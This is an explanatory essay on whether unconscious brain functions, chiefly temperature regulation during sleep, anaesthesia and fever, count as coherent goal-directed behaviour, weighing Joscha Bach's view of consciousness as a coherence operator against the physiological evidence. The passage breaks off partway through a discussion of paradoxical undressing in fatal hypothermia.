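# Whether unconscious brain functions such as temperature regulation count as coherent goal-directed behaviour

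## The argument, the reply and the terms they use

A person asleep in a cooling bedroom keeps a body temperature near 37 °C. Blood vessels in the skin narrow, so less heat escapes. If the blankets are too warm, the vessels widen and the skin sweats. The sleeper does not decide to do any of this or remember it in the morning. The brain regulates breathing, blood pressure and digestion with just as little attention from the person, day and night.

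In the philosophy of mind, some people hold that consciousness is what makes behaviour coherent, meaning roughly that it keeps a creature's actions from working against one another. Temperature regulation during sleep looks like a counterexample, because it is complicated and goes well without anyone being aware of it. Defenders of the idea can reply that they meant only voluntary behaviour, which temperature regulation is not. Who is right depends largely on what "coherent" and "voluntary" mean, and to a lesser extent on physiology.

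The claim under attack, the target claim, is that coherent behaviour needs consciousness. The objection to it has four steps:

1. If coherent behaviour needs consciousness, then no process that runs without consciousness is coherent behaviour.
2. In dreamless sleep, the control of body temperature runs without consciousness.
3. The control of body temperature is coherent behaviour.
4. So coherent behaviour does not need consciousness.

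Someone who makes the reply grants the first two steps and rejects the third:

5. In the target claim, "coherent" describes voluntary behaviour that pursues its goals without undermining them.
6. The sleeper's temperature control is not voluntary.
7. So premise 3 is false in the sense that matters, and the conclusion does not follow.

Premise 2 specifies dreamless sleep because a dreamer is having experiences. A waking example would be weaker because an office worker, though also unaware of the blood vessels in her skin, is conscious of other things, and a defender of the target claim could suspect that being awake somehow contributes. Few people would dispute the premise itself. An article in Medical Xpress (2018) comes close to it, stating that non-conscious brain systems reliably carry out respiration and digestion, often without our awareness. The article also treats conscious thoughts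 and intentions as products of non-conscious processing. Even if that is right, the target claim could still be true, because a product can have effects of its own, but consciousness would be a less obvious place to look for the source of order.

### Versions of the target claim

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist who founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC), has developed one version of the idea. Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach — Consciousness as a coherence-inducing operator* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a talk in which he describes consciousness as an operator, meaning a rule physically at work in the brain that turns one state of the mind's representations into the next. On this account, consciousness, like running software, is not an object. The operator changes how well the representations fit together, normally for the better. Bach conjectures that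 it is the simplest algorithm for this purpose that self-organising tissue can arrive at. CIMC's *Foundational White Paper* makes the same idea part of the institute's research programme, alongside "second-order perception", which means perceiving one's own perceiving.

Bach's favourite illustration is an orchestra. In an interview that Intel published, he compares some fifty brain areas to instruments that listen to their neighbours and improvise. He says the orchestra can play without a conductor, as a free-jazz band does, and that the conductor's purpose is to create coherence in the mind. Closer to Truth's *Bach’s Cortical Conductor Theory* summarises an earlier, more anatomical version, which places the conductor in the prefrontal cortex, where it directs attention and settles conflicts between other areas. Bach wrote in 2019 that people without the conductor would be like sleepwalkers,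 still able to perceive and move in a coordinated way but "without central coherence and reflection." By his own account, then, a good deal of orderly behaviour would survive the loss of the conductor.

Bach has since clarified the limits of the claim. He told the podcast host Rutt, in *EP 334 Worldviews*, that coherent behaviour can be hardwired into a Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner) or a Waymo (a self-driving car), neither of which needs consciousness like ours. Hardwiring a cat seems very hard, so he thinks evolution could more easily produce one that becomes coherent by the mechanism people use, and he infers that cats are conscious. His claim is about the easiest route to coherence for a certain kind of brain. The machinery of the sleeper's temperature control is mostly inborn, so it presumably belongs with the Roomba, and the objection does not refute Bach's position. A better counterexample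 would be an animal that learns, organises itself and ends up acting coherently with nothing like a conductor inside.

A contributor to a forum discussion about whether intelligent agents grow more coherent offered a looser version of the argument. The contributor suggested that humans have "more of a conscious outer loop" than other animals and that this loop has power over the separate drives beneath it, but admitted to arguing from intuition. This claim is also one of degree, and a single coherent process without consciousness does not undermine it.

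Merker (2007) comes closer to the strict claim, using neuroscience. The brain processes a great deal of information in parallel, but an animal can only walk in one direction at a time. Merker argues that a system in the upper brainstem converts this parallel processing into the limited, sequential form that coherent behaviour requires, and he links the same system to consciousness. He uses it to explain why mammals still behave purposively after experimenters have removed the cortex, and why children born without a cortex show signs of being conscious. If he is right, coherent behaviour and consciousness share some machinery. It would take a further argument to show that experience itself, rather than this machinery, makes behaviour coherent.

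The strict claim, about what coherent behaviour needs, is still the useful one to test because one clear counterexample can refute it. Testing a claim about what raises coherence would require comparing creatures or states, and nobody yet knows how to do that well.

### What "coherent" can mean

*Coherence as Purpose*, a forum note by Dellago, who labels it "riffing", gives three examples of coherence: a craftsman at work, a functional organisation, and a healthy body as opposed to "one fighting itself". The examples are similar, but they mix several properties that need to be kept separate in this dispute.

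The least demanding of these is coordination, which means that the parts of a thing work together. The sleeper's body is clearly coordinated, since when the room cools, the vessels of the hands and feet narrow together and the sweat glands stay inactive. But coordination can still lead to disaster, as when a rowing crew pulls in perfect time towards a weir.

Bach uses "coherence" to mean consistency among mental representations. Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee, in *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)*, describe the principle as minimising "constraint violations", with consciousness directing attention to places where representations conflict. Someone who sees a stick bend at the waterline but feels that it is straight has such a conflict, and resolves it by working out that the water bends the light. In his conversation with Rutt, Bach compares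 the process to a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers. The copies must agree on who holds each coin, and the regions of a brain must likewise arrive at one picture of the world.

The reply uses "coherence" in yet another sense, which this report follows from here on unless it specifies otherwise: the degree to which behaviour serves a consistent set of goals without undermining them. A survey that ranked animals, people and machines used a similar definition. Behaviour is self-undermining when it works against the goal it serves, or against another goal of the same agent, with no compensating gain. A marathon runner wrecks her legs for a week, but the race is not self-undermining because she cares more about finishing. A man who skips lunch to lose weight, and is then so hungry that he eats twice as much at dinner, has undermined himself. His beliefs about his diet may be perfectly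 consistent while he does this, so consistent beliefs do not establish that behaviour is coherent.

The strength of the objection depends on what "coherent" means. If it means coordination throughout, premise 3 is obviously true and the argument succeeds, but it refutes a claim that Bach also rejects, since his sleepwalkers are coordinated. If it means consistency among mental representations, premise 3 is doubtful at best, because it is unclear whether the signals passing between skin, spinal cord and brain are mental representations. On the remaining reading, the objection depends on whether temperature control has a goal and whether it ever works against that goal, and settling either question requires empirical evidence.

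The objector cannot switch between senses of the same term. If the objector takes the target claim in Bach's sense and premise 3 in the sense of coordination, both premises sound true, but the conclusion does not follow from them.

### How the reply could win too easily

The reply has its own weakness, which is that many people would define a "voluntary" act as one that somebody consciously chooses. Under that definition, the narrowed target claim becomes the claim that consciously chosen behaviour, if coherent, needs consciousness. This is true by definition, so it can have no counterexample and teaches us nothing. Some theories of consciousness do link it to voluntary action, but the link is meant as a discovery about brains, which it cannot be if it is already part of the definition.

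Voluntary behaviour can be defined without reference to awareness, as behaviour that the agent can start, withhold or alter according to what the agent wants. This can be tested by changing what a person stands to gain and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Someone who is offered money to keep a hand still will keep it still, but the same offer will not stop their pupils from narrowing when a lamp shines in their eyes.

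"Wants" has to refer to something an observer can read from behaviour, such as what an animal will work for and what it leaves alone once it has had enough. If it meant conscious desire, the argument would again be circular. The term should also not be read so broadly that it covers the sleeper's sweating, which stops when the body has cooled because there is no more excess heat to lose. To show a want, the sweating would have to stop while the excess heat was still there, if cooling were no longer worth having.

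Under this criterion, unaware and involuntary are different properties. A student who raises a hand to ask a question acts voluntarily and knows it. Hiccups are involuntary, but the person notices them, while the narrowing of a pupil is involuntary and goes unnoticed. A voluntary act without awareness is harder to assess. A man deep in conversation may push up his glasses and be unable to report it a second later. If his usual hand is holding a full cup, he uses the other, but it is less clear whether he can also refrain. Perhaps he can stop only once somebody has pointed out the habit and he has begun to notice it. That would be a finding about people that supports the reply, but the definition also allows for the opposite finding.

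A person can be aware of a behaviour without being aware of its goal or its cause. A woman shivering in the cold knows that she is shivering, so temperature control is not wholly hidden from her. She may or may not know that shivering warms her, and she is not aware of the nerve signals that trigger it. A report that someone was "unaware" therefore means little unless it specifies what they were unaware of.

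### Targets, feedback and five questions

Physiologists use the term homeostasis for keeping internal conditions, such as temperature or blood sugar, within the range the body needs. The body does much of this by negative feedback, in which a departure from a target triggers a response that makes the departure smaller. If a sleeper's target temperature is 37.0 °C and their temperature slips to 36.6 °C, the body responds by saving or producing heat, and these responses fade as the gap closes. The feedback is called "negative" because the response opposes the change.

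The target in such a system is called the set point, meaning the value that the system appears to defend. A system can appear to defend a value that no part of it stores or represents. For example, when a tap runs into a bucket with a hole near the bottom, the water rises until the outflow matches the inflow. If someone pours in an extra litre, the level falls back to where it was. The same may be true of some set points in the body.

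The bucket also shows how little it takes to be goal-directed in the control sense, which means tending to reach or keep a certain state despite disturbances. Theories of goal-directedness disagree about whether this is enough for having a goal. Researchers who study learning reserve the term "goal-directed action" for behaviour that depends on the result the animal has learned to expect from the action and on how much it now wants that result.

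Asking the same five questions about body temperature and each of the other cases separates these properties. The strongest counterexample to the claim that coherence needs consciousness would be behaviour that, without awareness, restores its target, finds other means when one fails, does not work against its own end and stops when its result loses its value. The reply could not be used to dismiss such behaviour as involuntary. A fully conscious person who keeps defeating his own purposes would be a much weaker counterexample, because the claim is not that consciousness guarantees coherence.

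1. Does it restore a target after a disturbance? This tests for goal-directedness in the control sense, and the bucket passes.
2. Can it use other means when one is blocked? The bucket fails here: plug the hole and the water simply rises to the brim.
3. Do its parts work against its end? This is the test for self-undermining, and it requires saying first what the end is.
4. Can it be withheld or changed when the result is no longer wanted? A yes makes the behaviour voluntary, whatever the agent notices.
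5. Is there awareness, and of what? The candidates are the behaviour, its goal and its cause.

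## How the brain holds body temperature without awareness

Physiologists divide the body into a shell, mostly skin, whose temperature follows the surroundings, and a core, which contains the brain, the spinal cord and the inner organs. Temperature control protects the core, which in people can tolerate a larger fall below its usual 37 °C than rise above it. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, quote Walter Cannon, the physiologist who coined the word "homeostasis", as saying that a fall to 24 °C is not always fatal, but that a lasting temperature of 42 or 43 °C is dangerous because proteins in nerve cells start to clot.

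A thermoeffector is any means by which a body gains, keeps or loses heat. Some are behaviours, such as moving into shade or putting on a coat. Others are autonomic responses, which are responses of glands, blood vessels and inner organs that are normally outside voluntary control. Shivering uses muscles that a person can also move at will, but physiologists class it as involuntary too because it starts and stops without being willed. *Regulation of Body Temperature by the Nervous System* (Tan and Knight, 2018) reports that animals generally try behaviour first. A sleeper can do little of this, so relies mostly on involuntary responses.

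### From cold skin to shivering

If the sleeper's blanket slides to the floor, her skin cools quickly while her core stays as warm as before. Nerve endings in the skin contain TRPM8, a protein channel that opens in mild cold. *Central circuitries for body temperature regulation and fever* (Nakamura, 2011) reports that in a room at 10 °C, mice without this channel get less heat from their brown fat (a tissue that burns fuel to make heat) and end up colder than normal mice.

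The signal travels to the spinal cord, where it splits into two branches. *Central control of body temperature* (Morrison, 2016) describes one branch that runs to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and underlies the feeling that the skin is cold and where. The other branch runs to the lateral parabrachial nucleus, a group of cells in the brainstem, and triggers shivering and the autonomic responses. Nakamura and Morrison (2007) worked out the brainstem route in rats in *A thermosensory pathway that controls body temperature*.

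The signal travels from the brainstem to the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. Some neurons there respond to the brain's own temperature and, when warm, inhibit the cells that drive heat production. Cold signals reduce these neurons' activity, which lifts the inhibition and allows cells elsewhere in the hypothalamus and in the brainstem to switch on the thermoeffectors. Morrison cautions that direct evidence for the role of the warm-sensitive neurons is still missing, and that most of the detail comes from rodents.

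The thermoeffectors start at different core temperatures. Badjatia (2012) reports in *Shivering* that in healthy people the skin's blood vessels narrow when the core falls to 36.5 °C and shivering begins at 35.5 °C. Tan and Knight suggest that the order depends on how much energy each response uses. Narrowing the vessels takes little energy, while shivering and heat production in brown fat take a lot.

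Cold skin can trigger these responses before the core has lost any heat. Nakamura describes experiments in which briefly cooling the skin of anaesthetised rats made them shiver, burn brown fat and raise their heart rate, although their brain and core temperatures barely changed. Physiologists call this feedforward control because the body responds to a disturbance before it affects core temperature, whereas negative feedback begins only after the temperature has deviated.

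### Heat

On a hot night the same system cools the body. Warmth excites different nerve endings from cold, though researchers still disagree about which protein detects it. Nakamura and Morrison (2010), in *A thermosensory pathway mediating heat-defense responses*, traced the route by which warm skin triggers the body's defences in rats, and it passes through a neighbouring part of the same brainstem nucleus. In the preoptic area, warm skin and warm blood both strengthen the inhibition that cold weakens. Heat production drops and blood vessels in the skin widen, so more warm blood flows near the surface. If that is not enough, the sleeper sweats. Sweating starts at a higher temperature, possibly because it uses up water. Dogs pant instead, and rats spread saliva on their fur.

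### When the branch for feeling is gone

Because the sensory pathway forks in the spinal cord, experimenters can interrupt one branch and leave the other intact. Nakamura cites experiments in which damage to the thalamus eliminated the cortex's electrical response to changes in skin temperature, yet cooling the skin still raised heat production. In other experiments, animals that had lost the neocortex and most of the striatum, a large structure beneath it, still raised their metabolism when their skin cooled. At least in these animals, the same sensory signal therefore produces the feeling of cold skin and the response to it separately.

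Yahiro, Kataoka and colleagues (2017), in *The lateral parabrachial nucleus, but not the thalamus, mediates thermosensory pathways*, extended the test to behaviour. They let rats walk between two floor plates for 20 minutes, one at a comfortable 28 °C and the other at 15 or 38 °C. Five rats with damage to the thalamus avoided the cold and hot plates about as well as five undamaged rats. When the researchers silenced the brainstem nucleus in other rats, those rats stopped avoiding the plates. They spent more than half the test on the 38 °C plate, and in a companion experiment on that plate, brain temperature rose to 38.5 °C after the same treatment.

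The experiment does not show that the rats with thalamic damage were aware of nothing when they sought comfort, so Nagoya University (2017) went too far in writing that they could not "feel" temperature. The damage removed the usual route for judging how warm the skin is and where, but Yahiro and colleagues themselves suspect that the brainstem route contributes to comfort and discomfort. A rat might have felt uneasy on the hot plate without being able to tell that heat was the reason. The experiment does cast doubt on the claim in *Perioperative Hypothermia in Surgical Patients* that behavioural control requires conscious perception of body temperature.

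### What proportional control can do

A little arithmetic shows how much stability a simple feedback rule can produce. Suppose a body at temperature T loses heat in proportion to the gap between itself and the outside temperature Ta, so that heat loss is k(T − Ta), where k describes how easily heat escapes. Suppose it also produces heat in proportion to how far it has fallen below a reference temperature T*, so that heat production is G(T* − T). The gain, G, describes how strongly it responds. The temperature stops changing when loss and production are equal:

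k(T − Ta) = G(T* − T)

Solving for T gives:

T = (kTa + GT*)/(k + G)

The values k = 1, G = 9 and T* = 37 are illustrative and do not describe a real body. With these values, T settles at (20 + 333)/10 = 35.3 °C when it is 20 °C outside, and at 33.3 °C when it is 0 °C outside. A 20-degree fall outside therefore lowers body temperature by only 2 degrees. In general, body temperature changes by the fraction k/(k + G) of any change outside, so raising G to 99 would cut the fall to 0.2 degrees.

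The body in this example never reaches 37 °C, because at that temperature it would produce no heat and would start to cool. An observer who knew only the temperature at which the body settled would infer a set point of 35.3 °C on one day and 33.3 °C on another, although the equation uses a reference of 37 °C on both days.

A person with a core temperature of 33.3 °C would be hypothermic, and feedforward from the skin is one reason people normally stay warmer than that. If we add a second source of heat that depends only on the outside temperature, k(T* − Ta), the balance becomes k(T − Ta) = G(T* − T) + k(T* − Ta). The solution is now T = T*, or 37 °C, whatever the outside temperature. This works perfectly only if the skin senses the outside temperature perfectly and the body can produce all the heat required. Neither condition holds, but even a rough version would remove most of the error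 before feedback had to correct it.

### One set point or several loops

The physiologist Harold Hammel proposed in 1965 that the preoptic area works by a rule of this kind. Bechtel and Bich give his equation:

R − Ro = αR(Th − Tset)

Here R is the body's metabolic level, Ro is its level at rest, Th is the temperature of the hypothalamus and Tset is the set point. The constant αR sets the strength of the response, and for heat production it must be negative so that cooling the brain increases heat production. Hammel proposed that warm-sensitive neurons measure Th, neurons indifferent to temperature supply Tset, and two other kinds drive heat loss and heat production. On this view, the set point is a physical thing in the brain, like the dial on a thermostat.

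Hammel's model requires a set point that can change. In experiments on dogs, he estimated the set point (Tset) at 38.8 °C in a room at 23 °C and at 41 °C in a room at 13.3 °C. He explained the difference by supposing that cold skin raises the set point, which puts the brain below target even if it has not cooled. This accounts for feedforward, the body's response to cold before brain temperature falls, but an equation with a separate term for skin temperature would account for it equally well.

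Evelyn Satinoff argued in 1978 that body temperature has more than one controller. Rats with damage to the preoptic area had poor autonomic responses to heat and cold but still used behaviour to regulate their temperature. Damage to the lateral hypothalamus, a neighbouring region, could impair learned responses without affecting autonomic ones. It is hard to see how a single controller could produce both results. Satinoff proposed controllers at many levels of the nervous system, each with its own set point, with the higher levels adjusting the lower ones.

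In a passage from *Thermoregulation* (2007) that *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* quotes, Romanovsky describes independent loops, each with its own incoming and outgoing nerves, and denies that the brain needs to compute an overall body temperature or compare it with anything. The loops coordinate only because they all act on the same body. When shivering warms the blood, that blood also reaches the loop for sweating, so the two loops need no message between them. Romanovsky wanted to replace the set point with a "balance point", the temperature at which heat gains and losses happen to even out.

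Two separate control loops could together look like a single agent. Suppose one loop produces heat whenever core temperature is below 36.8 °C and the other loses heat whenever it is above 37.2 °C, so they never run at the same time. Although neither loop contains the value 37 °C, an observer would see an animal that seemed to want to stay near that temperature, warming itself when cold, cooling itself when hot, and doing neither in between.

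Suppose the thresholds were moved so that heating ran below 37.4 °C and cooling ran above 37.0 °C. If each loop changed the flow of heat by 100 watts per degree, then at 37.2 °C the body would generate 20 watts with one and shed 20 watts with the other. Its temperature would be as steady as before, but it would be burning fuel and losing water for no gain. The coherence of the first arrangement comes entirely from where the thresholds lie. They presumably evolved that way because an animal that sweated and shivered at once would need more food and drink than its neighbours. The loops resemble Bach's free-jazz band, which plays without a conductor, except that the loops need no signals from each other.

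Kanosue, Crawshaw and colleagues (2010), in *Concepts to utilize in describing thermoregulation*, accept that the mechanisms are largely independent but think Romanovsky rejected too much. According to Bechtel and Bich, their objection is that any temperature at which a body settles counts as a balance point, even if nothing regulates it. The leaking bucket has a balance point too. In the body, by contrast, several mechanisms actively defend one variable, the core temperature. Kanosue and colleagues propose the term "regulated Tcore" for the defended value, which need not exist as a signal anywhere in the brain.

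Researchers still disagree about whether a single thermostat controls body temperature. *Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat* describes a thermostat in the hypothalamus with a set point for core temperature. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* treats the threshold of each thermoeffector as its own set point, and *Temperature modulates PVN pre-sympathetic neurones via transient receptor potential ion channels* says that how the brain coordinates its responses is unresolved. The brain-damage experiments and the separate thresholds make one master thermostat unlikely. They don't show how far the loops influence one another, though in Morrison's model they at least share input from the skin.

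The loops make it unclear whether temperature control involves "a consistent set of goals", the phrase used in the argument about consciousness. If Romanovsky is right, no part of the sleeper's brain may have the goal of staying at 37 °C, although her responses work together as if one did. That would lead people to deny that temperature control is coherent if they think coherence requires a represented goal, but not if they look only at whether the behaviour undermines itself.

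### Under general anaesthesia

Surgical patients tend to get cold, so anaesthetists have measured what happens to these thresholds when people lose consciousness. *Are Non-Contact Thermometers an Option in Anaesthesia?* reports that in an awake person, only a few tenths of a degree separate the core temperature at which sweating starts from the one at which the skin's vessels narrow. Within this band, the body does not act to warm or cool itself. General anaesthesia lowers the thresholds for narrowing the vessels and for shivering by 2 to 3 °C, which makes the band many times wider. At 35.5 °C, an awake person starts to shiver, while a patient under a general anaesthetic may show no response.

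*Effect of Prewarming on Perioperative Hypothermia* reports that blood vessels narrow under general anaesthesia at a core temperature of about 34.5 °C. An unconscious patient whose core has fallen that far therefore still conserves heat, which is crude negative feedback without awareness. A defender of the target claim could reply that consciousness may supply the precision, since core temperature stays within tenths of a degree with consciousness but drifts by whole degrees without it.

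The drugs are a more likely explanation. Inhaled anaesthetics act directly on the hypothalamus and the spinal cord, and the size of the effect depends on the drug and the dose. *Perioperative Hypothermia* reports that ketamine seems to disturb temperature control least, and *The Effect of Remimazolam Compared to Sevoflurane on Postoperative Shivering* states that the sedative midazolam does not significantly impair it. These exceptions are only limited evidence that temperature control continues without consciousness, because ketamine often leaves patients with vivid dreamlike experiences and doctors often give midazolam in doses that do not abolish consciousness.

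Spinal anaesthesia is a better comparison because the patient can be awake. *Effect of Prewarming on Perioperative Hypothermia* reports that heat loss is as common and as severe as under general anaesthesia. The injection blocks the nerves that would narrow the blood vessels and make the muscles shiver in the lower body. It also lowers the core temperature at which the brain triggers these responses, but *Comparative study between Dexmedetomidine and Ondansteron for prevention of post spinal shivering* puts that drop at only about 0.5 °C. So an awake patient can have poor temperature control for reasons unrelated to awareness.

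An experiment with rats removes most of the remaining doubt, because the animals were anaesthetised throughout. *Central circuit controlling thermoregulatory inversion and torpor-like state* reports that their brown fat at first responded normally, making more heat when the skin cooled and less when it warmed. The experimenters then injected the preoptic area with a drug that silences neurons. The response reversed, so that cooling the skin reduced heat production and rewarming increased it. The normal response returned as the drug wore off. The state of this one small region therefore determined whether the response defended body temperature or amplified the effect of the skin's warming or cooling.

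### During REM sleep

Researchers can compare temperature regulation during waking and ordinary sleep without using drugs. An experiment at Stanford in the 1970s hinted that sleep affects this regulation. In *How did I come to sleep research and stay there?*, a researcher recalls keeping a kangaroo rat in a closed metal box, heating and cooling its hypothalamus, and getting readings that were "all over the place". After fitting a clear lid, he saw that the readings varied because the animal was sometimes awake and moving about, with a hypothalamus very sensitive to temperature, and sometimes apparently asleep.

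People and other mammals alternate between non-REM sleep and REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements and the most vivid dreams. According to *The Direct Cooling of the Preoptic-Hypothalamic Area*, temperature control works fully in waking and in non-REM sleep but not in REM sleep. The experimenters implanted small metal probes in the preoptic area of rats and cooled it for 40 or 120 seconds. This raised the blood level of a hormone that increases heat production through the thyroid gland when the rats were awake, but not when they were in REM sleep. Because the experimenters cooled the brain itself, insensitive skin cannot explain the difference.

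The rats control their temperature better in dreamless sleep than when they dream, assuming that they dream at all. If consciousness kept temperature control in order, the reverse should be true. The change is milder in people. *Sleep and thermoregulation* reports that they still sweat in REM sleep, though less. Dreams also occur outside REM sleep, so the comparison is rough, but it is still a good reason not to infer that a response disappeared because awareness was lost.

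### Temperature control and the five questions

Body temperature returns to its target after a disturbance such as exercise, which can heat the core by several degrees. But the target also changes. Cannon gave a normal daily range of 36.3 to 37.3 °C for people, and Bechtel and Bich mention camels that let their temperature rise to nearly 41 °C by day and fall to 34.2 °C at night, which spreads the heat load over 24 hours.

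The system can also use other means of controlling temperature when one is blocked, but only from a fixed set. Tan and Knight explain that dehydrated animals lose less heat by evaporation and more by means that need no water. The rats with preoptic damage used behaviour instead. Nothing suggests that the involuntary part of the system can find a new way to keep warm.

Under ordinary conditions, the parts of the system do not work against keeping the core at a safe temperature. They can work against other goals, because producing heat takes a lot of energy. A mouse living at 4 °C uses about 60 per cent of its energy to keep warm. When food is scarce, mice let their temperature fall below 31 °C and become inactive. This is not self-undermining, because it gives up one goal for the sake of another. Fever and death from cold are harder to classify.

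Dehydration complicates the question of whether these responses can be withheld when their result is no longer wanted. Morrison notes that dehydration reduces the drive to sweat, which protects the circulation from collapse. Sweating then weakens while the excess heat is still present, but this doesn't show that it depends on a want, because cooling is still valuable to the dehydrated animal. Losing more water has become dangerous, and the nervous system has a built-in connection that reduces sweating for that reason. It has no such connection for most other reasons to stop. Doctors sometimes cool patients deliberately to protect the brain, and Badjatia describes how shivering then counteracts the treatment, so that staff have to suppress it. A patient who understood the treatment and wanted it to work would presumably still shiver. These responses therefore fail the test for voluntary behaviour.

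The sleeper in dreamless sleep is not aware of any part of this process. If she were awake, she would notice the shivering but not the burning of her brown fat. Even the cold she felt would come from a signal passing through the thalamus, while the signal that made her shiver would take a different branch.

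## Fever and death from cold as tests of self-undermining

In a fever, the body's temperature controls raise its core temperature above the usual 37 °C, and some people dying of cold take off their clothes. If either case is self-undermining, the system that keeps the sleeper warm does not meet the reply's standard. A defender of the target claim could then dispute premise 3 without arguing about what is voluntary.

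### How an infection makes a warm person shiver

In *Is Fever Beneficial?* (1986), Kluger defines fever as a rise in regulated body temperature that results from a higher set point. Someone in a sauna gets hot without having a fever, because their body is still sweating to cool itself.

When immune cells meet bacteria or a virus, they release signalling proteins. Cells in the walls of the brain's blood vessels respond by making prostaglandin E2, a small fat-like molecule. *Central regulation of brown adipose tissue thermogenesis and energy homeostasis* describes the next steps. Prostaglandin E2 binds to a receptor called EP3 on neurons in the preoptic area that normally limit heat production. It probably quiets these neurons, and the cells they were inhibiting then switch on brown fat and narrow the blood vessels in the skin.

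*Neural Mechanisms of Inflammation-Induced Fever* gives evidence that the production of prostaglandin E2 is the decisive step in fever. Inflammatory proteins made in the brain cause fever only if they lead to its production. In animals that otherwise cannot develop a fever, restoring prostaglandin E2 production in the preoptic area brings back a temperature response.

Suppose an infection raises the core temperature below which a patient's skin vessels narrow from 36.5 to 38.5 °C, and the temperature below which she shivers from 35.5 to 37.5 °C. Her normal core temperature of 37.0 °C is now below both thresholds, so her skin turns pale and she shivers. She also feels cold and may fetch another blanket. The shivering stops once her core passes 37.5 °C, but the vessels stay narrow until it reaches 38.5 °C. When the infection subsides and the thresholds drop back, 38.5 °C is too warm, and she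 sweats until she is near 37 °C again.

Blomqvist (2024), in *Prostaglandin E2 production in the brainstem parabrachial nucleus facilitates the febrile response*, points out that the nervous system must suppress sweating and its other defences against heat for a fever to develop. Otherwise the body would get rid of the extra heat straight away. Two studies that Blomqvist discusses suggest that this suppression happens in the parabrachial nucleus, the brainstem relay for signals from warm and cold skin. They found that prostaglandin E2 also acts there.

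A fever that raised only the thresholds for heating would undermine itself by creating the wasteful overlap with cooling described earlier. The coordination between heating and cooling is more striking if there is no central thermostat. *Parental management of childhood fever and associated factors* criticises the thermostat picture of fever and instead describes the model of independent loops. On that model, a fever stays coherent only because several loops shift in the same direction.

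A fever looks like a failure if the goal is a body temperature of 37 °C, because the patient starts there and uses energy to get hotter, but it may be a success if the goal is to survive the infection, provided that the heat harms the infection more than it harms the patient.

### Whether the heat helps

Kluger thinks animals are unlikely to have kept fever if it had no survival value, because it uses so much energy. Each extra degree raises the body's metabolic rate by about 10 per cent. Fish, frogs and crayfish also warm themselves after an injection of bacteria, so the response is probably hundreds of millions of years old. *Fever integrates antimicrobial defences, inflammation control, and tissue repair* gives his view some support. It mentions a herpesvirus that makes decoy molecules, which delay the host's fever and let the virus multiply more.

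Lizards allow a more direct test because they warm themselves mainly by moving to warmer places, so an experimenter can control their temperature by controlling the room's. *Fever in the Lizard Dipsosaurus dorsalis* (Vaughn, Bernheim and Kluger, 1974) reports that a desert iguana in a chamber with a range of temperatures keeps its body close to 38.5 °C, and that these lizards develop a fever of about 2 °C after an injection of the bacterium *Aeromonas hydrophila*. For *Fever and survival*, Kluger, Ringler and Anver (1975) infected lizards with the live bacterium and kept them at 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C. A higher temperature significantly increased survival. The experimenters chose the temperatures, so the result can't be explained by healthier lizards being better at finding warmth.

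That explanation is harder to exclude in the follow-up experiments that PBS's *Function of Fever* describes. Kluger infected 13 iguanas and let them use sunlamps. Twelve warmed themselves and survived, and the other did not warm itself and died. He then gave 12 other infected iguanas a fever-reducing drug. Five developed no fever and died, while seven became feverish despite the drug and survived. If the five deaths had been random among the 12 lizards, the chance that exactly the five without fever would die was 1 in 792. But a lizard that is already dying may be too weak to reach the lamp, so the illness could explain both the missing fever and the death.

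Heat does not help every animal against every infection. *A novel application of bubble-eye strain of Carassius auratus* reports that goldfish infected with a different bacterium died sooner at 33 °C than at 25 °C, although that 8 °C difference is far larger than a typical fever. In *Elevational variation in body-temperature response to immune challenge in a lizard*, researchers injected lizards with a substance that provokes an immune response. Alpine lizards did not change their preferred temperature, and lizards from lower ground chose a cooler one.

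Trials in people have not settled the matter either. In the HEAT trial (Young and colleagues, 2015), 700 adults in intensive care with a temperature of at least 38 °C and a probable infection randomly received either paracetamol or a placebo. *Therapeutic hyperthermia for the treatment of infection* reports a temperature difference of about 0.5 °C between the groups and no difference in deaths after 28 or 90 days. Compared with placebo, stays in intensive care were shorter for survivors on paracetamol (3.5 days instead of 4.3) but longer for patients on paracetamol who died (10.4 days instead of 4). The suggested reason is that temperature affects how ill doctors think a patient is. A 2021 meta-analysis of 13 trials comparing fever-reducing drugs with placebos had similar results.

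The two groups in the HEAT trial differed by only half a degree, so the trial may have compared patients with a fever to patients with a slightly lower fever. Both groups also had antibiotics and intensive care, which could hide any benefit that fever has for people without those treatments.

*Let fever do its job* (Wrotek, LeGrand and colleagues, 2020) argues for leaving most fevers alone and cites two trials of stronger cooling that researchers stopped early because deaths were higher in the cooled group. One used chilled saline in patients with meningitis. The other used cold circulating water in patients with septic shock and stopped after enrolling 436 of a planned 560 patients. But both treatments aimed to bring patients below normal temperature, so the trials are better evidence that hypothermia is dangerous during an infection than that fever is useful.

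Hospital records give mixed evidence on whether fever harms patients. Wrotek and colleagues cite a study of 269,078 intensive-care patients with infections in Australia and New Zealand, in which lower temperatures were associated with more deaths. Some of those patients may have been cool because they were too ill to develop a fever. Among surgical patients, *Association of early acetaminophen administration with mortality in surgical intensive care patients* links early paracetamol to a 37 per cent lower rate of death in intensive care. *Paracetamol therapy and outcome of critically ill patients* reports a similar link in four intensive-care units, but it was weaker in patients with a fever. If paracetamol saved lives by lowering fevers, the link should have been stronger in those patients.

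There is therefore good evidence that fever helps desert iguanas with one bacterial infection. For patients in intensive care, placebo-controlled trials show neither a clear benefit nor a clear harm from lowering a fever, and they provide little evidence about people at home with flu.

### Heat stroke, undressing and burrowing

In heat stroke, the core overheats although the set point stays normal, which Kluger classes as a breakdown of regulation. Overheating can make itself worse, because a warmer body produces more heat. If heat production rises by 10 per cent per degree, a body that produces 100 watts at 37 °C would produce about 133 watts at 40 °C. This extra heat comes from ordinary chemistry, not from the temperature controls.

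People dying of cold sometimes remove their clothes, which forensic doctors call "paradoxical undressing". Wedin and colleagues (1979), in *"Paradoxical undressing" in fatal hypothermia*, collected 33 cases from Swedish police reports, mostly from the winter months, although some happened at temperatures above freezing. They describe the undressing as the victim's last effort, followed almost immediately by unconsciousness and death.

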